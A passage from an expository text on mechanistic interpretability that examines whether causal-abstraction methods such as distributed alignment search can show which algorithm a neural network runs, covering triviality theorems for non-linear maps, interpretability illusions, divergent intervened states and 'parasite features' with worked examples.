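If the parts match exactly on every value they could receive, the network and its explanation also agree under intervention. Overwriting a wire changes only what the next box receives. If the explanation of that box is correct for all inputs, it is correct for the new one, and the same holds for every later box.

Lorenz and Tull make a similar connection for causal abstraction in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026). In their component-level abstraction, each component of the algorithm corresponds to a piece of the network's diagram, and each piece has its own commuting condition. In the hand-built equality network, B1 corresponds to the piece that turns the first two inputs into the first two hidden units. On the input pair (1, 0), this piece produces (1, 0), which the map sends to "different". Applying B1 directly to the input pair also gives "different".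 The gate C corresponds to everything between the four hidden units and the output.

Two commuting diagrams that share a side form a larger one that also commutes. A match for each gate therefore extends to any circuit built from those gates, including circuits that the network doesn't contain. Lorenz and Tull prove that component-level abstraction implies a weaker kind, which only requires the two models to give consistent answers to a chosen set of queries, such as queries about the effects of interventions. Like this weaker kind, an exact transformation is a condition on whole runs.

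In practice, researchers test parts on a limited set of values, and the guarantee covers only those values. Suppose a box adds two numbers that are always equal on ordinary inputs. A researcher might explain the box as doubling the first number and ignoring the second, and this explanation has an error of 0 on ordinary inputs. But if someone intervenes and sets the first number to 3 and the second to 5, the box returns 8, while the explanation predicts 6. An interchange intervention on the second number alone would also expose the mistake.

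Gauderis and colleagues leave this choice to the researcher. Measuring d on ordinary data tests whether the explanation fits how the parts behave without intervention. Including data from interventions also tests whether it is causally faithful. An explanation can therefore satisfy their definition without passing the tests that causal abstraction requires. They see the two approaches as complementary because DAS needs a candidate algorithm and a set of possible maps to start from, and compressive refinement could supply candidates. They haven't yet shown this on a trained network, and they say that automating the search would first require efficient ways to measure faithfulness and complexity.

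The choice of distance matters as much as the choice of data. For the two-box network, the error in the first box is 3 if d takes the largest error over the four inputs, 1.5 if it takes the average, and 0 if only the input 1 matters. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that interpreting a network always requires some scale of precision and some way of measuring it, and that both depend on the interpreter's purpose. Someone who needs a guarantee about a safety-critical system has reason to use the largest error, while the average may be enough for someone who only wants to steer the network's behaviour roughly.

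## Whether every network can be mapped to every algorithm

Causal abstraction requires a map that keeps a network and an algorithm in agreement under intervention, but the definition alone does not limit how complicated the map can be. Philosophers debated a similar freedom in choosing a map decades before anyone applied causal abstraction to trained networks, when they asked what it takes for a physical object to carry out a computation.

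### Putnam, Searle and Chalmers

Hilary Putnam proposed in 1967 that an object runs a computation if some map takes its physical states to the states of a computational model, so that each change in the object matches a step of the model. In 1988 he claimed that every ordinary physical system meets this condition for every finite-state automaton, a machine that moves between a finite number of states by fixed rules.

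Suppose a stone's temperature is 20 degrees in the first minute, then 21, 22 and 23 in the next three, and an automaton alternates between "on" and "off". If we map 20 and 22 to "on" and 21 and 23 to "off", the stone goes through the automaton's states in the right order. Other maps would match the same four temperatures to any other sequence of four states.

In 1992, John Searle argued more broadly that physics alone does not determine which symbols a system manipulates, because the same physical states allow incompatible readings. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism* (Ma and Kanai, 2026) repeats Lerchner's example of one varying voltage that people could read as Beethoven's Fifth Symphony, as the same music backwards and inverted, or as a series of stock prices.

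Geiger and colleagues point out that these arguments use computational models whose states have no internal parts and place very few requirements on the map. The stone's map also only has to fit what the stone actually did. If someone had cooled the stone to 10 degrees with cold water, the map would have assigned no computational state to that temperature.

David Chalmers replied in 1996 by requiring more structure. The states of his combinatorial state automata are lists of values instead of single labels. To implement such an automaton, a physical system must have parts that correspond to the entries in the list, and the causal relations among those parts must mirror the automaton's rules, including the rules for situations that never arise. To run the three-gate equality algorithm, the stone would need separate parts for B1 and B2, which relabelling its temperatures does not provide, and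 changing only the part for B1 would have to change the answer.

Geiger and colleagues offer causal abstraction as a precise version of Chalmers's idea. Requiring agreement under intervention rules out the stone but not every arbitrary map, because a network has far more internal structure than a stone's temperature, and an unrestricted map can exploit that structure.

### A theorem about unrestricted maps

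In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Denis Sutter and three colleagues prove that, under five assumptions, any algorithm for a task is an abstraction of any network that solves the task. They use input-restricted distributed abstraction, the version described earlier that gives each layer its own invertible map. The assumptions are:

1. It is possible to list the inputs one by one, as with all finite strings of text or all images of a given size.
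2. Different inputs always produce different activations, in every layer.
3. In every layer, for each possible answer, some choice of activations makes the network give that answer without a tie.
4. The network is deep and wide enough for each variable of the algorithm to have its own neuron, in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
5. The network gives the right answer for every input.

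The second assumption fails for some networks, such as the hand-built equality network, whose first hidden layer is all zeros for both (0, 0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 0, 0). But Sutter and colleagues prove that a transformer with random starting weights satisfies the assumption with probability 1, if its numbers have unlimited precision. They also found no two inputs with the same activations in the small networks they trained. The third assumption can fail in language models with large vocabularies, which may be unable to produce certain tokens, though earlier research suggests this is rare.

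The proof relies on the second assumption. If every input produces different activations in a layer, those activations determine the input, and therefore every variable that an algorithm would compute from it. The alignment map can then transform the activations so that a single coordinate identifies the whole input.

This makes the variables readable, but interventions must also have the right effects. Mixing coordinates from two inputs creates a state that never occurs in an ordinary run. The proof can therefore match that state with any unused activations, and it uses ones from which the network produces the algorithm's answer.

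### The construction for four inputs

One example network has only four possible inputs and a layer of two neurons. The network outputs "true" whenever the first neuron's activation is positive. The algorithm first computes B1, which is 1 if the first two objects match, and then computes the answer from B1 and the last two objects in a single step.

| Input | B1 | Correct answer | Activations | New coordinates |
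|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: (A, A, B, B) | 1 | true | (0.3, 0.9) | (1, 1) |
| 2: (A, B, C, D) | 0 | true | (0.7, 0.1) | (2, 2) |
| 3: (A, B, C, C) | 0 | false | (−0.2, 0.4) | (3, 3) |
| 4: (A, A, B, C) | 1 | false | (−0.5, 0.8) | (4, 4) |

The activations at this layer are arbitrary, except that the sign of the first one gives the right answer. The network has already computed the answer by this layer, so the only remaining step is to check that sign.

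The alignment map replaces each pair of activations with the input's number, written twice. The first new coordinate stands for B1. Its values 1 and 4 mean the first two objects match, and 2 and 3 mean they differ. The second, spare coordinate records the base input.

With input 1 as the base and input 2 as the source, copying the first coordinate gives (2, 1). None of the four inputs has these coordinates, so we can decide which activations they stand for. In the algorithm, B1 is now 0 while the last two objects still match, so the answer should be "false". We therefore choose activations whose first value is negative. The next table lists every swap into input 1.

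| Source | Coordinates after the swap | Activations assigned | Network's answer | Algorithm's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1) | (0.3, 0.9) | true | true |
| 2 | (2, 1) | (−1, 0) | false | false |
| 3 | (3, 1) | (−2, 0) | false | false |
| 4 | (4, 1) | (1, 0) | true | true |

The nine other pairs of different inputs work the same way, so all 16 interchange interventions succeed. The map stays invertible as long as each mixed pair of coordinates gets its own activations, which is always possible because infinitely many activations lead to each answer.

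A different algorithm fits just as well, one in which the first coordinate stands for whether the last two objects match instead of the first two. We can keep the same coordinates for the four inputs and change only some of the free choices. For example, (3, 1) must now lead to "true", because the last two objects match in input 3 and the first two match in input 1.

For algorithms with several steps, Sutter and colleagues build the map layer by layer. The spare coordinates carry forward the values of all earlier variables, including any changes that earlier interventions made.

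Allowing only values that real inputs produce doesn't help, because every copied coordinate in the example already comes from a real input, and the freedom lies in how the coordinates are combined. A rotation offers much less freedom, since its effect on two independent directions in this layer determines its effect on every state. Sutter and colleagues say that the triviality problem does not arise for linear maps.

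To build the map in the example, we had to know the algorithm's answer after every swap and how the network would respond to the activations we chose, so the resulting agreement is no evidence that the network uses B1. Sutter and colleagues call the general construction an extreme form of overfitting.

### Learned maps on hierarchical equality

Gradient descent may fail to find a map that exists, so Sutter and colleagues repeated the DAS experiments with three kinds of alignment map. The identity map leaves the neurons as they are, so the researchers searched for the best group of neurons for each variable. The linear map is an orthogonal matrix, which can rotate or reflect a layer's activations. The non-linear map is a reversible neural network. It splits the activations into two halves and repeatedly adds to each half a learned function of the other, so subtraction undoes each step.

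For hierarchical equality, they trained networks with three layers of 16 neurons to over 99% test accuracy. The theorem doesn't strictly cover this task, because the inputs are lists of real numbers. The identity map generally gave the lowest IIA. With linear maps, the IIA for the three-gate and B1-only algorithms fell substantially in the third layer, as in the original study. With a ten-layer reversible network as the map, the IIA for both algorithms was nearly perfect in all three layers.

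Researchers use such drops to work out where a network computes something. The linear results suggest that B1 and B2 are available early and that the final answer has mostly replaced them by the third layer, but the non-linear results don't show this. The drop indicates where a linear map stops being able to isolate the variables, which may differ from where the network stops holding information about them.

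Complex maps also achieved high IIA on untrained networks. In the best of five runs, the most complex map reached over 80% for the three-gate algorithm in the first layer of an untrained network, compared with about 50% by chance. Simpler maps gradually reached similar IIA as the network trained. IIA was also higher with larger reversible networks and with maps that gave more coordinates to each variable.

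For the algorithm whose intermediate variable was the identity of the first object, the IIA stayed near 50% with all three kinds of map. Sutter and colleagues suspect that their reversible network was too small, since further experiments suggested that the activations do encode the first object. Geiger and colleagues cite these experiments as evidence that reversible networks could not learn the required interventions. That is true of the first-object algorithm, but reversible networks reached nearly perfect IIA for the other two algorithms.

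### Language models that cannot do the task

Sutter and colleagues then tested Pythia, a family of language models, on indirect object identification, a task in which the model should complete a sentence with the name that has appeared only once. They used models with 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters and intervened on the middle layer of each.

Their algorithm has one intermediate variable, the order of the names. If a sentence introduces A and B and continues with "A gave it to", the order is ABAB and the answer is B. If it continues with "B gave it to", the order is ABBA and the answer is A. An interchange intervention copies the order from one sentence to another, which should change the answer whenever the two orders differ.

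Only the two larger models learned the task, but with non-linear maps, the IIA was perfect for untrained models of all four sizes. The trained models with 31 and 70 million parameters also matched the algorithm, though less well than before training. Sutter and colleagues suggest that the activations of these small models become concentrated in a few directions late in training, which would make the information harder to extract with the map.

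For the 410-million-parameter model, they compared maps at different points in training. The model starts to learn the task at around step 3,000.

| Alignment map | IIA over the course of training |
|---|---|
| Linear | Close to perfect only in the fully trained model |
| Reversible network, 1 or 2 layers | Perfect, but only later in training |
| Reversible network, 4 layers | High even before training, with a dip at step 1,000 |
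| Reversible network, 8 layers | Nearly perfect throughout, including before training |

They think the dip may come from a stage when the model relies on how common each word is and mostly ignores the context. If so, the middle layer would carry less information about the order of the names for a map of limited power to use.

The theorem assumes that the network solves the task, so it doesn't cover the untrained models. Sutter and colleagues accept that an algorithm for a task cannot be an abstraction of a network that fails at it. Without an intervention, applying the alignment map and then its inverse leaves the activations unchanged, so the network still gives the same wrong answers. An untrained Pythia model therefore doesn't implement the algorithm, whichever map is chosen.

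The IIA can miss this because it measures what happens after an intervention. Suppose the network in the four-input example gave the wrong answer for every input. The four swaps that use the same input as base and source would fail, but the other twelve would still succeed, giving an IIA of 75%. With 1,000 inputs, only one pair in 1,000 uses the same input twice, so a similar map could score 99.9% on a network that never gives a right answer without an intervention.

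In such a case the map is solving the task, using whatever information the network has preserved about the input. Even linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, which Sutter and colleagues take as a sign that these maps may also have learned the task. They report the network's accuracy without interventions, which exposes the problem when the model fails at the task but can't reveal a false interpretation of a model that succeeds.

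### Existence, learning and new inputs

The theorem proves only that a suitable map exists. As Sutter and colleagues stress, it doesn't show that anyone could learn the map from limited data, or that a learned map would work on new inputs. The map in the four-input example is just a list of choices and has no entry for a fifth input.

The learned maps did better than such a list, keeping their high scores on test inputs absent from training. Sutter and colleagues leave open why. But IIA was low when the test sentences for the Pythia models used names that were not in the training sentences. The map had apparently learned to handle particular names instead of finding a general representation of their order. In the Alpaca study, the map learned on a randomly initialised network also failed the transfer tests.

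These failures count against particular maps, but the definition of abstraction doesn't require a map to work on inputs outside the chosen set. Researchers still have to decide which maps to allow. Linear maps alone will miss anything the network encodes non-linearly, but if researchers allow every map, a perfect match is almost no evidence of which algorithm the network runs. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma. They see no principled way to trade a map's complexity against its accuracy, and recommend deciding case by case.

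### A circuit that stores the answer

Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem and argue that it is less damaging than it looks. Their test case, M*, is the equality circuit described earlier, in which D1 records whether the first two objects match and D2 holds the final answer. Nothing in the circuit stores B2, but B2 is 1 exactly when D1 equals D2.

| First two objects | Last two objects | D1 | D2 | B2, recovered from D1 and D2 |
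|---|---|---|---|---|
| match | match | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| match | differ | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| differ | match | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| differ | differ | 0 | 1 | 0 |

M* is harder to dismiss than the map for the four-input network because its translation is one short rule with no free choices, and swaps never produce a state that the circuit doesn't reach on ordinary inputs. For example, if both pairs match in the base and both differ in the source, copying B1 gives D1 = 0 and D2 = 0, which is the circuit's ordinary state when only the last two objects match. Someone who denies that M* runs the three-gate algorithm therefore has to object that the circuit never computes B2 and compares it with B1, not that the map is complicated or the activations are unnatural.

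Geiger and colleagues still count M* as an implementation, because the three-gate algorithm shows exactly how to control it. They say the same of the maps in the theorem, and suggest treating the proof as a method for controlling a network through any algorithm for its task, at least in principle. They compare the theorem with results such as Conant and Ashby's 1970 theorem that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. Such results are also inferences from successful behaviour to internal structure, with no restriction on the map between them.

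One problem with this permissiveness concerns representation. Geiger and colleagues hold that a part of a network can represent something because of the causal role it plays, and the algorithm specifies that role. If a network implements every algorithm for its task, it is hard to deny that it also represents whatever the variables of those algorithms stand for. In M*, they also have to identify the representation of "the first two objects match" with the operation that sets B1, which changes D1 and the rule for D2 together, rather than with a set of states.

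They avoid some of the awkward consequences by separating implementation from explanation. They find it hard to see what more than a causal match anyone could ask for when explaining only how one fixed system handles one fixed set of inputs. But researchers observe a small sample of a system's behaviour and almost always want to know what it will do with new inputs or after further training. If a child solves the equality task with shapes and faces, and we explain this by saying that the child uses the three-gate algorithm, we expect the child to succeed with arrows too, which an arbitrary map gives us no reason to expect.

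This position is consistent, but it makes the word "implements" much less informative. Under the theorem's assumptions, a network that solves hierarchical equality would implement the three-gate, B1-only and first-object algorithms, so saying that it implements one of them would give no reason to prefer that one to the others. If a faithful interpretation has to match how the network computes its outputs, implementation in this permissive sense is not enough for faithfulness.

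### Separating interpretation from implementation

Ma and Kanai respond differently to the older triviality arguments, focusing on consciousness. Some philosophers say consciousness cannot be computational because computation depends on how an observer interprets a system. Ma and Kanai's position, intrinsic computational functionalism, is that if consciousness is computational, it must depend on structure that a system has whether or not anyone interprets it.

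On this view, interpretation means labelling a system's states, while implementation refers to the causal organisation of the system itself. For example, an engineer decides that a certain voltage in a transistor counts as "1", but whether that voltage opens a gate or changes a stored value depends on the device, regardless of the label.

Ma and Kanai propose two conditions for a property to belong to the system itself. The property must stay the same under any renaming of the variables that leaves the system's dynamics unchanged. It must also depend on how the variables constrain one another, which interventions reveal, and not just on a sequence of states. The stone's computation meets neither condition, because it depends entirely on the labels and on one sequence of temperatures.

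Ma and Kanai illustrate the conditions with a Hopfield network, whose activity settles into one of several stored patterns. A small disturbance dies out, while a large one can send the network to a different pattern. A lookup table could reproduce the same inputs and outputs, but disturbing its internal states would not reveal this organisation. They fix what counts as a variable and which interventions to consider before making this comparison, whereas the theorem allows both choices to vary. The four-input network is little more than a lookup table with a sign check, yet under a suitable map it responded to every swap as if it used B1.

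Their framework has a place for such choices. They distinguish three kinds of decision in describing a system:

- The observer assigns labels to states, which is arbitrary.
- The researcher chooses the system's boundary, its variables and the possible interventions, guided by theory and evidence.
- With those choices fixed, the system's own dynamics determine how finely to distinguish its states, given a criterion such as how well interventions predict the next state.

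Ma and Kanai argue that a choice of variables, unlike a label, can be wrong about a system if interventions on those variables don't have the predicted effects. This answers Searle's general claim, because choosing variables is not just naming states. An alignment map also does more than rename states, since it changes which variables can be intervened on. But the maps in the theorem pass Ma and Kanai's test, because every intervention in the chosen set has exactly the predicted effect.

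Ma and Kanai's second ground for rejecting a choice of variables is that it hides stable relations that a competing choice would capture. This could count against the four-input map, whose coordinates hide the fact that the answer depends on the sign of one neuron. It would not clearly count against M*, where both descriptions are short and each fully captures the circuit's behaviour. Ma and Kanai acknowledge that their account contains no principle by which the system itself selects its variables.

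## Whether a successful intervention shows what the network itself does

The theorem on unrestricted maps doesn't cover linear ones, and most researchers who use DAS learn only a rotation, which is linear. But even with a simple map, an intervention can change the output by activating a pathway that the network never uses on its own, and the output alone doesn't show whether this has happened.

### An effect from two idle directions

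Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, built a tiny network in which this happens. It copies a number x to its output y through three hidden units:

h = (x, 0, x), y = 2h2 + h3

The first unit holds x but has no connection to the output, so Makelov and colleagues call it disconnected. The second unit is dormant, meaning that it is 0 for every input but would change the output if set to another value. Only the third unit carries x to the output.

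With 1 as the base and 5 as the source, the hidden states are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). Copying the third unit from the source into the base gives (1, 0, 5) and the correct output, 5. Intervening instead along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2, which mixes the first two units equally, adds 2 to each of them and gives (3, 2, 1). The output is then 2 × 2 + 1, which is also 5.

The third unit still holds the base's value. The intervention took its information about the source from the disconnected unit and changed the output through the dormant unit. If we instead copy both units in full, the state is (5, 0, 1) and the output stays at 1.

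Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 small on indirect object identification. They looked for the variable that records whether the repeated name comes first or second in the sentence. Wang and colleagues had found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 pass this information to the Name Mover heads, and that the layer 8 MLP (the block of neurons after that layer's attention heads) contributes little. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to find one direction in this MLP and another in the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output.

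The table gives the average percentage by which each intervention reduced the model's preference for the right name over the wrong one. A value above 100% means that the model prefers the wrong name on average, which is the aim of the swap.

| What the intervention copies | MLP in layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| The direction found by DAS | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Only the connected part of that direction | 13.5% | 127.5% |
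| The full activation | −8% | 123.6% |

The MLP has 3,072 neurons but writes to a residual stream of 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its activations have no effect on its output. For an MLP direction, the "connected part" is what remains after removing those dimensions, and for a residual-stream direction, it is the part that the Name Mover heads can read. Removing the disconnected part eliminates most of the MLP direction's effect, and copying the whole MLP slightly strengthens the right answer. The residual-stream direction's effect hardly changes under either test.

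DAS found an even stronger direction after the researchers replaced the MLP's weights with random ones, so the effect doesn't require anything the MLP learned. They expect similar directions in most unused MLPs that lie between two communicating components. They recommend searching in the residual stream instead, where no earlier component at that position can bypass the intervention, and looking for evidence beyond the change in output.

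They also found such directions in a larger model, GPT-2 XL, for facts such as the location of the Eiffel Tower. This helps explain why researchers had earlier been able to edit a fact by changing the weights of a layer that didn't seem to store it. The edit can create a new route through the layer, so its success doesn't show where the fact was stored.

### The reply from the DAS researchers

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion" and view these directions as discoveries about how networks represent information. Geiger also co-wrote the 2024 conference version of Makelov et al.'s paper.

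Their main objection is that the test on the connected part can reject a faithful direction. In the three-unit network, the output weights respond only to the direction (0, 2, 1). The third unit's direction is (0, 0, 1), and the part of it that lies along (0, 2, 1) is (0, 0.4, 0.2). With a base of 1 and a source of 5, intervening with this part gives an output of only 1.8. The test would therefore classify the third unit as an illusion, although it is the only unit that carries x to the output.

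The figure of 1.8 depends on leaving the vector at its shortened length of about 0.45, whereas an intervention along a direction normally uses a vector of length 1. Wu and colleagues state in a footnote that rescaling to length 1 would make the loss larger, but in this network it removes the loss, and the output is 5. The mixed direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 then passes too, because its connected part also lies along (0, 2, 1). Without rescaling, the mixed direction keeps 40% of its effect and the third unit keeps 20%. With or without rescaling, the test can't separate the two directions in this network. It can be more informative in GPT-2, where the MLP's output weights respond to hundreds of directions instead of one.

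The reply's more general point doesn't depend on this calculation. The earlier layers determine the activations that real inputs produce, and nothing prevents those activations from varying along dimensions that have no effect on later layers. A faithful representation can therefore have a disconnected part.

Wu and colleagues also offer another reading of the three-unit network. Let p = h1 + h2 and q = h1 − h2. Both equal x on every input, and the output is y = p − q + h3, or x − x + x. On this reading, the network copies x in more than one way, and two of the copies cancel. The intervention along the mixed direction changes p but not q, so it breaks the cancellation and reveals a structure the network already had.

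Makelov and colleagues consider this reading for GPT-2 and admit that they can't rule it out, but they find it unlikely that strong contributions would so often cancel almost exactly. The reading would also have to hold for nearly every MLP between two communicating components, even though most circuits leave most MLPs out. Their argument depends on treating an MLP as a natural unit of explanation. They concede that calling an MLP's direction illusory becomes "much more tenuous" if a re-description may mix the MLP's activations with those of other components.

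The two groups also disagree about whether the effect is large enough to need explaining. The MLP direction reduced the preference for the right name by 46.7% but changed the answer in only 4.2% of cases. Wu and colleagues take this as a failure to find any relevant structure. They note that a drop in the right name's probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 would count as a reduction of about 50%. Makelov and colleagues had already argued in their original paper that several components often contribute to the same task, so three components with this effect would be enough to change the answer.

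For facts, the directions did change the network's answer, but Makelov and colleagues had trained each one on a single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues object that such a direction is probably overfitted and that it tests only the trivial algorithm "return the source's answer".

Comparing a direction with the full activation at the same site, as in the last row of the table, does not show whether the direction is faithful either. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) points out that the residual-stream direction, which Makelov and colleagues consider faithful, also has a larger effect than the full activation, 140.7% against 123.6%. A larger effect is therefore not enough to show that a direction is unfaithful. The MLP result is more suspicious because the full activation has the opposite effect.

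### Harmless and pernicious divergence

In the three-unit network, the intervention sets the dormant unit to 2, a value it never has for any ordinary input. Satchel Grant and three colleagues studied such states more generally in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. They call an intervened state divergent if it lies outside the set of states the network naturally reaches for the intended answer.

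Divergence is hard to avoid. Suppose the natural states for one answer fill a disc of radius 1 around the origin. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both on its edge, but combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc. Grant and colleagues prove that copying coordinates between natural states will eventually produce a state outside the natural set unless that set is a box aligned with the coordinate axes. They also tested three common methods, including Boundless DAS, on language models and found divergence with all three.

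Some divergence is harmless. If the later weights map a direction to zero, moving the activations along it doesn't affect later computation. The same holds if the network uses only the sign of a coordinate and the intervention changes only its size. But whether divergence is harmless depends on the claim, because a change that cancels out before the output can still mislead someone who wants to know what happens in between.

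Grant and colleagues call divergence pernicious when it activates a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive on natural states but affects the output after the intervention. In one of their examples, a hidden unit computes ReLU(a + b − c − d) from a state (a, b, c, d). The network answers A when the sum of this unit and two others is positive, and B otherwise. Natural states for A are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), and the unit is 0 in both.

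A common way to steer a network from B to A is to add the difference between the average states for the two answers, here (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding it to the B state (0, 0, 1, 0) gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5). The network now outputs A, but only because the unit is at 0.5, while the two units that normally produce A are both at 0. Moving the state to the nearest mixture of natural A states, (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), returns the unit to 0 and the output to B.

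The damage can also appear only when the context changes. Grant and colleagues extend the example with a third answer, C, and a signal from elsewhere in the network that favours it. After the intervention, the network still answers A when the signal is 0, so a researcher who tested only that context would judge the intervention successful. But a signal of 1 now makes the network answer C, whereas without the intervention the signal would have to exceed 1.25.

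Penalising divergence while learning the map can reduce the risk. Grant and colleagues add a term to the training of DAS that pulls each intervened state towards the average of natural states with the same values of the algorithm's variables. On the Alpaca price task, a small weight on this term reduced divergence without lowering the IIA. In a small artificial task, maps trained with a version of the term also worked better on classes absent from training.

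They state that less divergence doesn't guarantee the absence of hidden pathways, and they have no general test that separates harmful cases from harmless ones. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) takes up that problem and points out that there is nothing to check such a test against in a real network, because nobody knows which interventions succeed for the right reason. The size of the change is not a reliable guide. *Whose Effect Is It?* notes that an interchange intervention along a learned direction can activate a dormant pathway, even though it never moves a state further than the distance between the base and the source.

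### A gender neuron that does nothing

The dormant unit in the three-unit network is never active on ordinary inputs, so researchers at least have a sign to look for. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a false link that needs no such unit. The maps in this paper are linear, unlike those in the theorem about unrestricted maps.

Their thought experiment starts with a language model that makes verbs agree with their subjects in number, as in "the key is" and "the keys are". A direction inside the model controls whether the next verb is singular or plural. They then add a neuron that is −1 when the subject is masculine and +1 when it is feminine. The neuron has no outgoing connections, so the new model gives the same output as the old one on every input.

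Suppose someone proposes an absurd algorithm that gives masculine subjects singular verbs and feminine subjects plural ones, so that the model should continue "the woman next to the counter" with "are". The model doesn't do this, but an alignment map can combine the idle neuron with the direction that controls the verb. Copying the combined coordinate from a sentence about a woman to one about a man then makes the verb plural. Sutter and colleagues call the result a parasite feature.

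To see how a linear map does this, write the model's state as (g, s), where g is the gender neuron and the verb is plural when s is greater than 0. All the sentences have singular subjects, so a masculine subject gives (−1, −1) and a feminine one gives (1, −1). Now describe the state with two new coordinates:

z1 = g, z2 = s − 1.5g

This is a translation, because g = z1 and s = z2 + 1.5z1 recover the original state. The coordinate z1 depends only on gender. But an intervention on z1 holds z2 fixed, not s, so each change of 1 in g also changes s by 1.5, which moves the original state (g, s) along the direction (1, 1.5).

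When the base is masculine and the source is feminine, the intervention changes z1 from −1 to 1 and leaves z2 at 0.5. The state becomes (1, 2), and the verb becomes plural. Neither the base nor the source sentence had a plural verb, and gender never controlled the verb in the original model.

The new state need not be unusual either. An ordinary sentence about several women could produce (1, 2), since its subject is feminine and its verb plural. Sutter and colleagues point out that in real models, too, the intervened state may be one that the model often reaches from other inputs. In that case, a penalty for leaving the natural states would not prevent the false link.

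### When a linear map can make the link

The general result needs two directions. A discriminative direction separates the inputs that have some feature from those that don't, as g does for gender. A steering direction controls some aspect of the output, as s does for the verb. Sutter and colleagues make three assumptions:

1. A steering direction exists. The output is of one kind whenever the state's component along it is above a threshold δ_steer, and of the other kind whenever the component is below −δ_steer.
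2. A discriminative direction exists. Every input with the feature has a component above δ_disc along it, and every input without the feature has one below −δ_disc.
3. The two groups of inputs are far enough apart, compared with the variation within each group. The two directions must not be parallel, and

gap / spread > (max + δ_steer) / (2δ_disc)

Here "gap" is the smallest distance between any natural state and a steering threshold, "max" is the largest absolute component of any natural state along the steering direction, and "spread" is the largest difference between two inputs in the same group along the discriminative direction.

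The inequality guarantees that some link strength meets both of the following requirements. Inputs from different groups differ by more than 2δ_disc, and the resulting push must be strong enough to carry even the most distant state past the far threshold. Inputs from the same group can differ by as much as the spread, and the resulting push must be too weak to carry a state across a threshold.

Suppose the gender neuron varies between 0.9 and 1.1 for feminine subjects and between −0.9 and −1.1 for masculine ones, so the spread within each gender is 0.2. Let δ_disc be 0.8 and δ_steer be 0.2, and keep s at −1. The gap is 0.8 and the maximum is 1. The left side of the inequality is 4 and the right side is 0.75, so any strength between 0.75 and 4 works. At a strength of 1.5, changing the gender raises s by at least 2.7 and makes the verb plural. Copying between two subjects of the same gender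 changes s by at most 0.3, so the verb stays singular.

Sutter and colleagues prove that, under these assumptions, some invertible linear map makes the proposed algorithm an abstraction of the network. The assumptions don't require the network to connect the feature with the output.

Pairs with the same gender show why the theorem seems to need one more assumption. The table lists all four combinations for the simple case where g is exactly −1 or 1.

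| Base | Source | State after the swap | Network's verb | Algorithm's verb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| masculine | masculine | (−1, −1) | singular | singular |
| masculine | feminine | (1, 2) | plural | plural |
| feminine | masculine | (−1, −4) | singular | singular |
| feminine | feminine | (1, −1) | singular | plural |

Copying from one feminine subject to another changes nothing, so the verb stays singular, but the algorithm requires a plural. For pairs within a group, the proof shows only that the output doesn't change. That matches the algorithm only if the network already gave the algorithm's answer without intervention, and this network doesn't do that for feminine subjects.

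The gender experiment has the same limitation. Sutter and colleagues included same-gender pairs in the training data, but the target for these pairs was "no change" instead of the verb the algorithm would produce, so the experiment tests whether gender can be made to control the verb, not whether the model matches the whole algorithm. Checking the model's ordinary outputs would be enough to reject the gender algorithm, but a parasite feature is harder to detect when the network solves the task.

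Rotations offer more protection, but not completely. A rotation must write along the direction it reads, so it can't strengthen the push. In the simple example, the best direction is (1, 1)/√2. Copying along it from a feminine source takes the masculine base from (−1, −1) to (0, 0), which is not quite enough for a plural. If the gender neuron took the values −2 and 2, the same rotation would raise s from −1 to 1 and the link would work.

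The rotation version of the theorem accordingly requires δ_disc to exceed max + δ_steer. It also limits how much inputs in the same group may differ, counting variation along both directions. A rotation can therefore find a parasite feature when the network encodes the unrelated feature strongly enough.

### Gender agreement and the carry digit

Sutter and colleagues used maps only slightly more flexible than a rotation to find parasite features in trained models. Each map rotates the whole state, then applies an invertible linear map to two of the rotated coordinates and leaves the rest unchanged. The intervention copies one of those two coordinates. They worked in the residual stream, which Makelov and colleagues had recommended as less prone to illusions.

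The first test used the gender algorithm on Pythia-1b, which has about a billion parameters and handles both gender and number agreement well. The map, trained on 400 pairs of sentences and tested on 50 others, gave gender strong control over the verb in many layers. Plain rotations also had some effect, but less consistently.

In another model, GPT-2 medium, rotations did as well as the more flexible maps, so restricting the map to rotations would not have prevented the false link. At the best layer, a rotation multiplied the odds of the intended verb form over the other form by about 13.

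The carry digit is a more realistic case because a researcher might believe the proposed algorithm. The task comes from the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, a set of tasks for comparing interpretability methods. To add two-digit numbers, the algorithm adds the ones digits, adds the tens digits, and uses a variable to record whether to carry a one. For example, 27 + 64 needs a carry and 18 + 11 does not. Copying the carry variable from the second sum to the first should change the first answer from 91 to 81.

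Llama-3.1-8B gets over 99% of these sums right, but the benchmark's researchers could not find the carry variable in it using rotations. With the more flexible map, Sutter and colleagues made the model's answers respond as the algorithm predicts, most reliably when they intervened in layer 20. Taken alone, this result might mean that the model has a carry variable that rotations are too simple to isolate.

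However, Sutter and colleagues also trained the same kind of map to make the carry change the answer by each amount from 1 to 9. These links make no arithmetical sense, yet every one succeeded on at least 96.6% of the tests. Success with a change of 10 is therefore weak evidence that the model uses the carry this way.

They also moved sums to many different points in the plane of the two learned coordinates and recorded how the answers changed. Sums with and without a carry form separate groups along one diagonal of the plane, but both groups lie in a region where the answer doesn't change. The answer rises or falls by 10 only when a sum moves along the other diagonal. So a sum without a carry can move to where the sums with a carry naturally lie and keep its answer, and the intervention changes the answer by moving the sum somewhere else.

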